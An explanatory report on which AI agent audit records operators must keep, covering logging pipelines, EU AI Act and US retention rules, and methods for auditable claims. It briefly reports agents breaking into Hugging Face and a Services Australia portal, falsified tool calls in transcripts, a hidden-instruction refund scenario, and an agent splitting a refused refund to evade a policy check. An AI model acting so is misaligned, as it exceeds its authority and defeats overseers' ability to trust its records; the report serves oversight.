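# Which AI audit records must be kept and which may be dropped

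## What an AI audit log contains and where records get lost

An AI audit log is the set of records that an operator, the firm or agency running an AI system, keeps so that someone other than the system's developer can later establish what the system did and under whose authority. The log's reader may be an auditor, a regulator, a court or an incident investigator. Audit logs matter most for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, and carries them out with little supervision. Agents produce so much log data that few operators can afford to deliver all of it reliably and store it for years, so operators have to decide which records they must keep and which they may drop.

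A bad decision comes to light when an investigator needs a particular record. The software may never have written it, it may have been lost on the way to storage, the operator may have deleted it on schedule, or someone may have altered it.

The transcripts studied after the Hugging Face break-in had several of these defects. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, most were missing small parts of the agent's activity, and over 7% contained tool calls that the agents had falsified in places.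 METR judged the falsifications it found small and easy to spot, and could still reconstruct the main course of events. But it was working from transcripts that OpenAI had saved, and OpenAI provided more when METR asked.

Other investigators have fewer records to start with. Brandy Wityak, a vice-president at the security firm LevelBlue, responds to incidents in which employees have used AI tools without their employer's approval. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), she describes clients who told her, three days after she asked for their logs, that they could not find them or had never stored them. Some wrongly believed they had been logging the events in question.

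### Records, traces and audit logs

A record is an entry about one event, such as a tool running with certain arguments at a certain time. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a typical format, in which each record has its own identifier, a precise timestamp, a label for the kind of event, a body with the details and a trace identifier. A trace is all the records that belong to one task or request. Their shared trace identifier lets a reader find them among millions of others and put them in order.

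How finely the software divides events into records affects what survives a partial loss. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog propose a log for coding agents that records the prompt, the model's reasoning, the tool call and the tool's result as separate events. The call and its result share an identifier, so a reader who finds a call without a result can tell that a record is missing or that the call never finished. The only compulsory fields are a session identifier, the name and version of the harness (the software that runs an agent, passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls), and at least one event with an identifier, a kind and a time. The model's name is optional, so an auditor may be unable to establish which model took an action even when the log satisfies the format.

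Operators also keep other logs, many of which contain the same events as the audit log. A debugging log helps developers find faults. It is often free text and covers only the places where a programmer happened to put a logging statement. Performance telemetry consists of measurements such as response times and error rates. Engineers mostly read these as averages, so losing a fraction of them seldom matters, whereas an audit may depend entirely on one record.

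Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, criticizes most operators for treating an audit log as an ordinary log stream with a compliance tag. Tallam wants every audit record to follow one fixed structure and to include the decision, the policy clauses behind it, whether the systems responsible for enforcing it did so, and the full chain of people and agents who delegated the authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives a similar list and adds the original request and the data the action touched. Existing products fall well short of this. A comparison in *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that observability tools, which engineers use to watch running systems, have no features for attributing responsibility or protecting records against alteration.

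The difference can be a single field. AlSayyad and colleagues' software records a summary of a tool call's arguments, which is usually enough to find a bug but may not be enough to establish who received a payment. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force has a comparable gap. Its seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

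### One action and its 45 records

In this example, a firm's agents perform 1 million actions a day, one of which is refunding a customer. The harness first assembles the model's context, which is all the input the model receives: instructions, the customer's messages, retrieved documents and the results of earlier steps. The model writes out some reasoning and requests a refund. A policy check approves the request, and the harness calls the payment system, which returns a result. Meanwhile, the harness writes 40 debug lines. The sizes below are illustrative.

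| Record | Number per action | Size per action | Volume per day | Treatment for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization decision | 1 | 0.5 kB | 0.5 GB | Mandatory |
| Tool call with arguments | 1 | 1 kB | 1 GB | Mandatory |
| Result | 1 | 0.5 kB | 0.5 GB | Mandatory |
| Snapshot of the model's context | 1 | 100 kB | 100 GB | Disputed |
| Reasoning trace | 1 | 10 kB | 10 GB | Disputed |
| Debug lines | 40 | 8 kB | 8 GB | Disposable |
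| Total | 45 | 120 kB | 120 GB | |

A mandatory record is one whose loss the operator must prevent or, failing that, detect and report. Detection and reporting are necessary because no pipeline is perfect and an unreported gap misleads readers about what the agent did. Tallam makes it a design requirement that readers can tell whether a record is missing or the agent took no action.

A disposable record is one that the operator may drop, sample or shorten under a rule fixed in advance. Sampling means keeping a chosen fraction of records or traces and discarding the rest. The rule must be fixed in advance because an operator who decides what to discard after an incident could discard the evidence.

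Records of the authorization decision, the tool call and the result are mandatory here because together they show who or what allowed the agent to act, what it did and what happened as a result. Laws may require additional records. The authorization record is useful only if a component other than the model writes it, because a model's own statement that it had permission is poor evidence that it did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends that a separate policy layer make the decision and record it with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval.

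The context snapshot and the reasoning trace are harder to classify as mandatory or optional. Suppose the refund was wrong because the customer's message contained hidden instructions to the agent. The three mandatory records would show a valid approval, a normal call and a successful payment, and only the snapshot would contain the instructions. Infosecurity Magazine asks for a record of where an agent's inputs came from and when it retrieved them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to capture reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

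Privacy and volume are both reasons not to keep complete logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers because it may hold the full task, the intermediate reasoning, personal data that the agent retrieved and details of access credentials. One partial solution, which Kainan and Hershman allow, is for a record to cite an input document by its address and its digest (a short fingerprint that changes if the document does) instead of including a full copy. This saves space, but it helps an investigator only while the document still exists at that address.

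If the firm treats both disputed types of record as mandatory, its mandatory volume rises from 2 GB to 112 GB a day. The debug lines take up little space, but they make up 40 million of the day's 45 million records, which matters for any component that handles records one at a time.

### Where records disappear

The logging pipeline is the path a record takes from creation through buffering, transport and storage to deletion. The refund's records can disappear at any stage, and each stage needs a different remedy.

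Some records are lost at creation because the system never writes them. Katie Knowles, a security researcher at Datadog, reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These included changes to how agents were shared, how users signed in and what the agents themselves logged. Microsoft's documentation listed activities as logged for which Knowles could find no events, so a customer who relied on the documentation had no reason to suspect a gap. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes an alleged flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that reportedly let users read and summarize files without leaving an audit entry until Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

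If an event is never recorded, nothing later in the pipeline can recover it, and Zhao notes that no field in the log can reveal it. An investigator needs an independent writer, a component outside the logged party's control that makes its own record of the same events. For the refund, this could be the payment provider's ledger, which would show that money moved even if the harness had logged nothing.

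A new record usually waits in a buffer, a temporary store in the memory of the machine that wrote it. Logging software, such as that of AlSayyad and colleagues, sends records in batches because sending them one by one would slow the agent down. A crash erases whatever is in the buffer. If the buffer fills up, the software must either discard records or make the agent wait. The firm in the example produces about 520 records a second on average. If they all passed through one buffer, a crash that erased five seconds' worth would destroy about 2,600 records, about 170 of them mandatory. The gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts may have a similar cause, since METR attributes them partly to resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran.

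Transport carries the batches over a network to a log server, and it can fail for weeks without anyone noticing. Starting on 2 September 2024, a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents (background programs, with no AI involved) stopped some of them from uploading log data. Microsoft had triggered the bug by fixing a different one in its log collection service. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that customers lost several weeks of records that they relied on to spot intruders.

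When this happens, a system can either fail closed, stopping the action it cannot log, or fail open, letting the action proceed unrecorded. AlSayyad and colleagues chose to keep the agent running. When remote export fails, their software writes to a local file instead, and logging failures "never block execution". This is sensible for debugging but risky for an audit log, because the only copy of a mandatory record may then be on the machine where the agent is working. If the local file also fails, the action goes ahead with no record.

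Records can also be lost after they reach storage. Zhao constructs a teaching case in which a firm must show that a person approved every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains no approval, and the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. An auditor therefore cannot determine whether the firm complied with its policy.

Stored records may also change. A digital signature makes an edit detectable, but as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, it does not prevent anyone from deleting the signed record. Integrity is therefore distinct from completeness. A log has integrity if the records in it have not changed since they were created, and it is complete if every event that should have left a record did so and that record is still there.

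The last stage is deletion, which is usually deliberate. An operator keeps a stored record for a retention period and then deletes it, but an incident may be discovered only after the record is gone. Wityak told Help Net Security that the first record lost is often the firewall's log of connections to AI services, which may be the clearest evidence of what data left a company and when.

An Australian case shows how slow discovery can be. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates. OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. On 18 September, 91 days after the break-in, Services Australia's security team was still reviewing logs to check that the agent had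 done no more than OpenAI had reported. Under a 90-day retention period, the records of the break-in would have been deleted on 17 September, before the review was finished.

### Delivery and retention

Operators often give a record a single grade of importance and let it settle two different matters: how reliably the pipeline delivers the record, and how long the operator keeps it. These are separate decisions. Tallam draws a similar line by specifying what audit records the system must emit and leaving their storage and retention to the enterprise. All four combinations have a use:

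| | Short retention | Long retention |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable delivery | Hourly counts of the records each component sent, which the log server compares with what arrived | The authorization decision for a refund |
| Best-effort delivery | Debug lines | A small sample of full traces, for comparing model versions over several years |

The firm uses the hourly counts to detect other missing records, which it can't do if the counts themselves are lost. Once it has compared the counts and found nothing missing, it may have little reason to keep them. The firm wants to keep the sampled traces for years, but losing a few does no harm.

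Spending more on retention cannot make up for unreliable delivery, or vice versa. If the firm's pipeline loses one record in a thousand, 3,000 mandatory records go missing every day, and storing the rest for ten years will not recover them. Even if every record had been delivered, a 30-day retention period would have left Services Australia with nothing to review by the time OpenAI's email arrived.

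Keeping the two apart also gives the firm more options for the disputed records. It could deliver every context snapshot reliably and delete each one after 30 days. It would then hold 3 TB of snapshots at any time, compared with 36.5 TB if it kept them for a year. This would limit both the storage bill and the amount of personal data at risk, but an investigator who heard of the incident on day 83 would find its snapshots already deleted.

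## Records the law requires and for how long

The firm in the example treats three records per action as mandatory because an investigator would need them. The law may require others. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has logging rules that apply across industries. Article 12 covers what a system must be able to log, Articles 19 and 26 cover who keeps the logs, and Article 18 covers the system's documentation.

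These articles apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification, screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by those laws is high-risk if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Neither annex covers customer refunds, so the logging articles don't apply to the firm's refund agents. If the firm also used agents to decide applications for consumer credit, those agents would be high-risk.

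### What a high-risk system must be able to record

The European Commission's *Article 12* has three short paragraphs. The first requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The provider meets this design requirement by building a system that can log events for as long as it is in service. The lifetime requirement does not set a storage period for any record.

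Article 26 indirectly obliges the firm using the system to leave logging switched on, because it requires users to follow the provider's instructions. Article 12 does not itself impose this obligation. As the data protection blog datenschutz notizen points out, the provider must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Paragraph 2 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The system must be able to record events relevant to:

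- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- post-market monitoring, in which the provider reviews experience with systems already in use;
- monitoring of the system's operation by the firm that uses it.

The examples datenschutz notizen gives of each require different records. To discover from its logs that a system has started rejecting candidates from one region, a recruiter needs each candidate's region and outcome. A hospital needs times and some measure of whether the priorities were right to find that its system for prioritizing emergency patients does worse on busy night shifts. A bank that wants to know whether its staff assess the AI's credit recommendations or approve them automatically needs a record of who reviewed each one and when.

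The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing an agent's underlying model or giving it a new payment tool might qualify. A reader can spot such a change only if the log identifies the model version and the available tools. Kainan and Hershman's proposed format makes the model's name optional, so it could record too little for a high-risk agent.

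Paragraph 3 names specific fields, but only for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a reference database. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
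- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Paragraph 3 requires input data to be logged only when it led to a match. If a camera system checks 50,000 faces in a day and finds 12 matches, the log must include the images behind those 12 matches but not the other 49,988. An auditor could use such a log to study false matches, but not to find out how many wanted people the system failed to recognize. Paragraph 2 still applies to these systems, so a provider may need to log more than the four fields.

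### Who keeps the logs and for how long

The Act requires both providers and deployers to keep logs. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* places a nearly identical duty on deployers.

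Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is hard to defend as appropriate if faults in a system usually take a year to emerge. Keeping logs for six months would have covered the Services Australia review. A 90-day deletion schedule would normally breach the Act if the logs came from a high-risk system.

Each party has to keep only the logs "under their control". If the firm builds its credit agent and runs it on its own servers, it is both provider and deployer and has to keep all the logs. If it buys an agent that the vendor hosts, the vendor probably controls most of the logs and the firm controls only what it has exported. A deployer that never obtains a copy has little to keep, but it depends on the vendor when something goes wrong.

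Both may lack access to some logs. For instance, a company other than the credit agent's provider may supply the underlying language model and hold records of each request. Article 25(4) requires the agent's provider and such suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This agreement is the obvious place to arrange access to the supplier's logs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, added breaches of Article 25(4) to the infringements that can lead to fines.

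Even firms that control their logs may struggle to show they comply. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Under both articles, the six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. According to datenschutz notizen, the minimum helps a firm justify keeping personal data for six months, but the firm must still consider what kind of data it is keeping.

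Article 26 itself contains one duty to delete. Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect must generally request authorization beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. That data could include the image that produced a match, which the system must be able to log. The most natural reading is that the duty to delete overrides the six-month retention requirement. The police must still note in the case file that the search took place.

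Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Documentation has a much longer period than logs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* gives the text, under which providers must keep five kinds of document for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service:

- the technical documentation;
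- the documentation of the quality management system;
- documentation of changes approved by notified bodies, which are the organizations that carry out outside assessments;
- decisions and other documents from notified bodies;
- the EU declaration of conformity.

In the system's fifth year, a regulator could therefore read a full description of what the credit agent was designed to log but find that the logs from its first year no longer existed. Mistakenly keeping the logs for ten years instead of six months would be expensive, because at 120 GB a day the firm's complete logs come to about 22 TB over six months and 438 TB over ten years.

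### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that firms needed were not ready. Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The amending regulation did not change the wording of these four articles.

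If a system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A provider can keep selling an unchanged design under this exemption if the first unit of that type and model went on the market before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The firm's credit agent could therefore be exempt from the logging articles for years if it entered service in 2027 and stayed the same. However, few agents stay the same, and replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

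The amending regulation also creates exceptions for products. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that certain duties under the AI Act can be limited. These include the provider's duties under Articles 12, 18 and 19, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. The AI Act's logging rules will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 12 and 19, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements need not reflect Article 26, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine may have no equivalent duty to keep its logs.

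### What the Act leaves open

Apart from the biometric fields, Article 12 states only the purposes that records must serve, and the provider decides which records do so. Two providers of credit agents could therefore log different events and both claim to comply.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or a breakdown in human oversight. The Act's text gives this some support, since a deployer can hardly monitor how a system operates without knowing what its human reviewers did. But Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so the necessary detail about human involvement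 will vary by system.

Articles 19 and 26(6) also leave it unclear whether a firm must keep everything the system logs. They refer to the logs that the system generates automatically, which, read literally, include the 40 debug lines in the example as well as the authorization decision. If all of the firm's million daily actions came from a high-risk system, six months of logs would take up 22 TB under the literal reading, compared with 366 GB for the three mandatory records alone.

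A narrower reading covers only events relevant to the purposes in paragraph 2. This seems more sensible, since it is hard to see why the legislature would list purposes and then require firms to keep records that serve none of them. But the text does not settle the matter. The firm could more easily defend discarding debug lines if its technical documentation defined which events belong in the Article 12 log and its software wrote debug lines to a separate log from the start. It would have more trouble defending the choice if it wrote everything to one log and decided later what to discard.

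The Act sets no tolerated loss rate either, so the firm cannot cite any percentage of lost logs as lawful. Under the Act, providers and deployers "shall keep" the logs under their control. A regulator might well accept occasional losses from a crash, though, if the remaining records still gave appropriate traceability.

The cause of a missing record may determine who is responsible. If the system could not record a relevant event, the provider may have breached Article 12. If the system recorded the event and the firm then lost the record, the problem falls under Article 19 or 26(6).

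### Whether logs must be tamper-evident

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act do not require tamper-evident logs, meaning logs in which a reader can detect any later alteration. They do not mention alteration, integrity, signatures or write-once storage. Many secondary pages claim that Article 12 does require such logs. Containment AI's *EU AI Act Art. 12* (2026), a vendor's page, tells firms that they must prove nobody has altered their logs. OriginStamp, a vendor that would benefit from a legal mandate, acknowledges that the Act requires logging but not tamper-proof logging.

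*Article 12 — The Black Box Requirement* argues more carefully. It concedes that Article 12 does not use the term "tamper-evident" but maintains that the duty to enable traceability implies it, because a log that someone can edit or backdate is not a proper audit trail. A falsified log would defeat the purposes in paragraph 2, which is a reason to protect the log somehow, but it does not show that the law requires tamper-evidence in particular. Strict limits on who can write to the log might be appropriate for one system and inadequate for another. The cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 may also affect how firms protect their logs, but the pages that say tamper-evidence is required base that claim on Article 12.

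The firm may still want tamper-evident logs because they are stronger evidence. It should record that this was its own choice, because a compliance team that thinks Article 12 requires a particular technology may buy that technology and neglect the records.

### The logging standards

Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. If the EU publishes a reference to a harmonized standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider following the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Two standards on AI logging are in preparation, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) links both to Article 12.

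ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It reached its final draft in spring 2026, when ISO's catalogue showed it in the last steps before publication. In September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the final draft. European standards bodies are also working to adopt it as a European standard, according to DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence*.

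The other, prEN 18229-1, has been a European project from the start. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies in May for enquiry, the stage at which they comment and vote. It was still under approval in September. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarizes the scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging, in any sector. The standard is mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so deployers may find less in it about their own duties.

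The firm can use the two drafts to plan its record format, but following them does not yet give it a presumption of compliance. Their published summaries do not mention an acceptable loss rate, so the final versions may not set one.

### Sector rules in the United States

Some sector rules are more specific than the AI Act about which records a firm must keep. They usually apply because of the business activity a record documents, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out.

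For example, section 1002.12 of Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. They must also keep the recorded information they used to evaluate the application and the notice with the reasons for any refusal. For a credit agent, that information could include documents that appear only in the snapshot of the model's context. The firm has so far classed that snapshot as disputed, but for US credit decisions it may have to keep at least the parts the agent used.

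Regulation B also affects what the records must show. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) explain in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that a lender's stated reasons for a refusal must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". They deployed agents to carry out identity checks for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found logs of tool calls, but nobody could trace them to the corresponding decisions. None of the agent frameworks by itself produced a sufficient record for each decision, so the developers had to record the messages passing between agents. This is the developers' account of a single deployment, but the same problem would affect any lender whose records of a decision lack a shared identifier.

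The rule on accurate reasons remains in force. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a circular on how the rule applies to AI. But Guda and colleagues note that the duty is in Regulation B itself and that amendments in 2026 left it unchanged. They also report that the model risk guidance issued by three US banking regulators in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. Lenders therefore cannot use that guidance to determine which agent records to keep.

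The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. As amended in 2022, the rule requires them to keep core accounts, such as ledgers and daily records of trades, for six years, and order tickets and business communications for three years. If an AI agent places an order or writes to a client about the firm's business, the firm must keep the ticket or message just as it would for an employee.

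Unlike Article 12, the rule also explicitly addresses alteration. A broker-dealer must store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion so that it can recreate the original. Its system must also automatically verify that the storage process is complete and accurate.

Both US agencies revise their rules, so a firm should take its deletion dates from the current Code of Federal Regulations. More than one retention period may apply to a record. If a credit decision falls under both the AI Act and Regulation B, keeping its records for six months satisfies only the AI Act. The minimum periods below are subject to data protection law and to any legal hold, which is a duty to suspend deletion because of a dispute or investigation.

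| Record type | Duty holder | Minimum period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk AI system, including the biometric fields in Article 12(3) | Provider, for logs under its control | Six months | AI Act, Article 19(1) |
| The same logs | Deployer, for logs under its control | Six months | AI Act, Article 26(6) |
| The same logs at EU financial institutions subject to governance rules | Provider or deployer | Kept with the documentation that financial services law requires | AI Act, Articles 19(2) and 26(6) |
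| Technical documentation, quality management documentation, notified-body documents and declaration of conformity | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service | AI Act, Article 18 |
| Consumer credit applications, information used to evaluate them, and decision notices | Lender | 25 months after notifying the applicant | Regulation B, section 1002.12(b) |
| Order tickets and business communications | Broker-dealer | Three years | SEC Rule 17a-4(b) |
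| Ledgers and daily records of trades | Broker-dealer | Six years | SEC Rule 17a-4(a) |

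## How to tell whether a record is needed as evidence

Article 12 of the AI Act states the purposes that logs must serve and leaves the operator to work out which records serve them. The operator can start with a question that someone may later have to answer, such as whether a person approved a payment, and check whether it could still be answered without a given record. If it couldn't, the record must be kept. If the remaining records would answer the question just as well, the operator may drop the record, unless a law requires it.

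*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for people who study agents' logs, also begins with the purpose of the analysis. It mostly assumes that the logs already exist, whereas an operator has to decide on the purpose before the software writes any logs.

### Turning a statement into an auditable claim

Firms often describe their agents too vaguely to check. Zhao gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. It is unclear whether approving a batch of emails in advance counts, what period the statement covers, and where an auditor should look for the approvals.

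Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the actions must meet, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that will settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule, which links findings to verdicts.

The definition adapts a practice from assurance work, in which practitioners check, before accepting an engagement, that they have suitable criteria and can obtain the evidence they need. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this check whatever the logs contain, because it names no policy and no records, so it can't help an operator decide which records to keep.

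An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in a set met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if the records show that each action complied and there is evidence that the records cover every action in the set. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose a firm claims that all of its million refunds were authorized. One proven violation contradicts this, even if half the other records are gone, while supporting it requires evidence about every refund. If the firm keeps only a tenth of its authorization records, it may still catch violations, but it can't show that there were none.

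### The March emails

For a teaching case, Zhao rewrites the firm's statement as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of Policy P-7. The policy requires each such email to be covered by a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. This claim is narrower than the original statement because it excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient.

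The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs every external email it delivers. The auditor uses the gateway's log to establish which emails went out, because the agent has no control over that log.

Zhao then varies the evidence. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step. The claim is undecidable because the configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent.

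In State B, the auditor also has logs for an email called tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant, and the authorization server recorded that a user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash. This email complied, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March to support the claim.

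State C concerns tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains no grant, only a confirmation in the agent's chat interface under the user's account. The gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved a grant, and it contains no grant covering this email. The email violated P-7, and it alone contradicts the claim about March. The records don't show what the user understood or intended when confirming.

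State D concerns tx-31, the email whose approval may have disappeared in a storage migration. The agent's log again has no reference to a grant, and it also lacks the identifier that would link the email to entries in other logs. The server's log for that hour no longer exists. The auditor can't tell whether anyone approved a grant, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, but the auditor should report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping.

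The agent's log lacks a grant in both C and D. The verdicts differ because the server's log is complete in one case and has a gap in the other. The operator should therefore treat the entire grant log as mandatory, along with whatever evidence shows it has no gaps. If the operator keeps only 99% of the grants, the grant for any unmatched email might be in the missing 1%.

Zhao has not tested the method on real logs. It works best for policies that an auditor can check field by field. A rule that the agent must not disclose identifying information requires a judgment about meaning, and an auditor may be unable to decide whether the agent complied even with a complete set of records.

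### Measuring coverage and fidelity

A log can omit an action or record it without the details that matter. *Auditable Agents* defines a measure for each defect. Both measures apply to policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations to other agents.

The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of these actions that appear in the log at all:

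ACR = relevant actions with at least one recoverable field ÷ all relevant actions

Record fidelity (RF) is an average over the actions that do appear. For each one, it takes the share of needed fields that a reader can recover, where the needed fields are the minimum for reconstructing the action's effect outside the system:

RF = average of (needed fields recoverable ÷ needed fields), over the actions that appear

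Suppose an agent takes five relevant actions while handling a refund:

| Action | Fields needed | Fields in the log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Order number, data returned | Both | 1 |
| Obtain authorization | Decision, amount, account | All three | 1 |
| Pay the refund | Amount, currency, account, result | Amount, result | 0.5 |
| Email the customer | Address, text | Address | 0.5 |
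| Change the customer's postal address | Old address, new address | No record | Not counted in RF |

Four of the five actions appear, so ACR is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. RF is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The missing address change lowers only ACR, and the missing account number lowers only RF. An operator needs both measures because a log that names every tool call but omits all arguments would have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity.

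A log can score well on both measures and still lack a field that an auditor needs. If the agent also made 95 order lookups and logged them perfectly, both measures would rise to about 0.99. The payment record would still lack the account, so an auditor could not tell whether the refund went to the account named in the authorization. *Auditable Agents* includes a short proof that any policy that depends on a field missing from all the relevant records is undecidable, however many events the log holds. The two measures are useful for tracking a log's quality over time, but they don't identify which records are mandatory, and the paper gives no guidance on what score is good enough.

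The number of relevant actions also has to come from outside the log. If the firm counted only the actions it had logged, its ACR would be 4 ÷ 4, a perfect score. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) defines a similar ratio and warns that missing records would be left out of the denominator. It recommends taking the expected number from an independent source, such as a workflow specification or the rules of a gateway that tool calls pass through. In State E of Zhao's case, the independent source is the mail gateway, which lists four emails while the agent's log lists only three.

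### Applying the test to hard cases

**Refused and failed actions.** A record of a refused action can help an auditor tell whether an agent was working around a policy, even though the refused action changed nothing outside the system. *Auditable Agents* describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the approval and the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working around the policy. Similarly, if the policy check refused a $900 refund and the refund agent then made nine refunds of $100, each of the nine would look normal in a log that left out the refusal.

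Brömme lists rejected approvals among the records that an operator must always capture. Kainan and Hershman quote an OWASP security requirement to record the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome of the decision. Recording the parameters matters most when an action is refused, because no later tool call will contain them. Recording refusals need not slow an agent much. *Auditable Agents* reports tests in which software that checks each tool call and records whether it allowed, blocked or held it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, though the paper's authors were testing their own software.

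Records of errors can matter as much as records of refusals. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a customer support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when it exceeds the limit on requests to the order system. Without the error record, an investigator might blame the model for the bad advice. The paper recommends that developers keep the actions an agent attempted, any error codes, and the state of the tool before and after.

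Model and policy versions take up only a few bytes each, but losing them can leave an auditor unable to reach a conclusion from thousands of otherwise complete records. If P-7 had changed on 16 March and the grants did not name a version, an auditor might not know which rules applied to an email sent that day. To check whether the agent in use was the one the firm had documented, Zhao would compare the identifiers of the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval step with those in force. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds the harness version, the scope of the agent's credentials and any human overrides to that list. The firm can store each policy or set of instructions once and put only its identifier in the records, provided it keeps the text for as long as any record refers to it.

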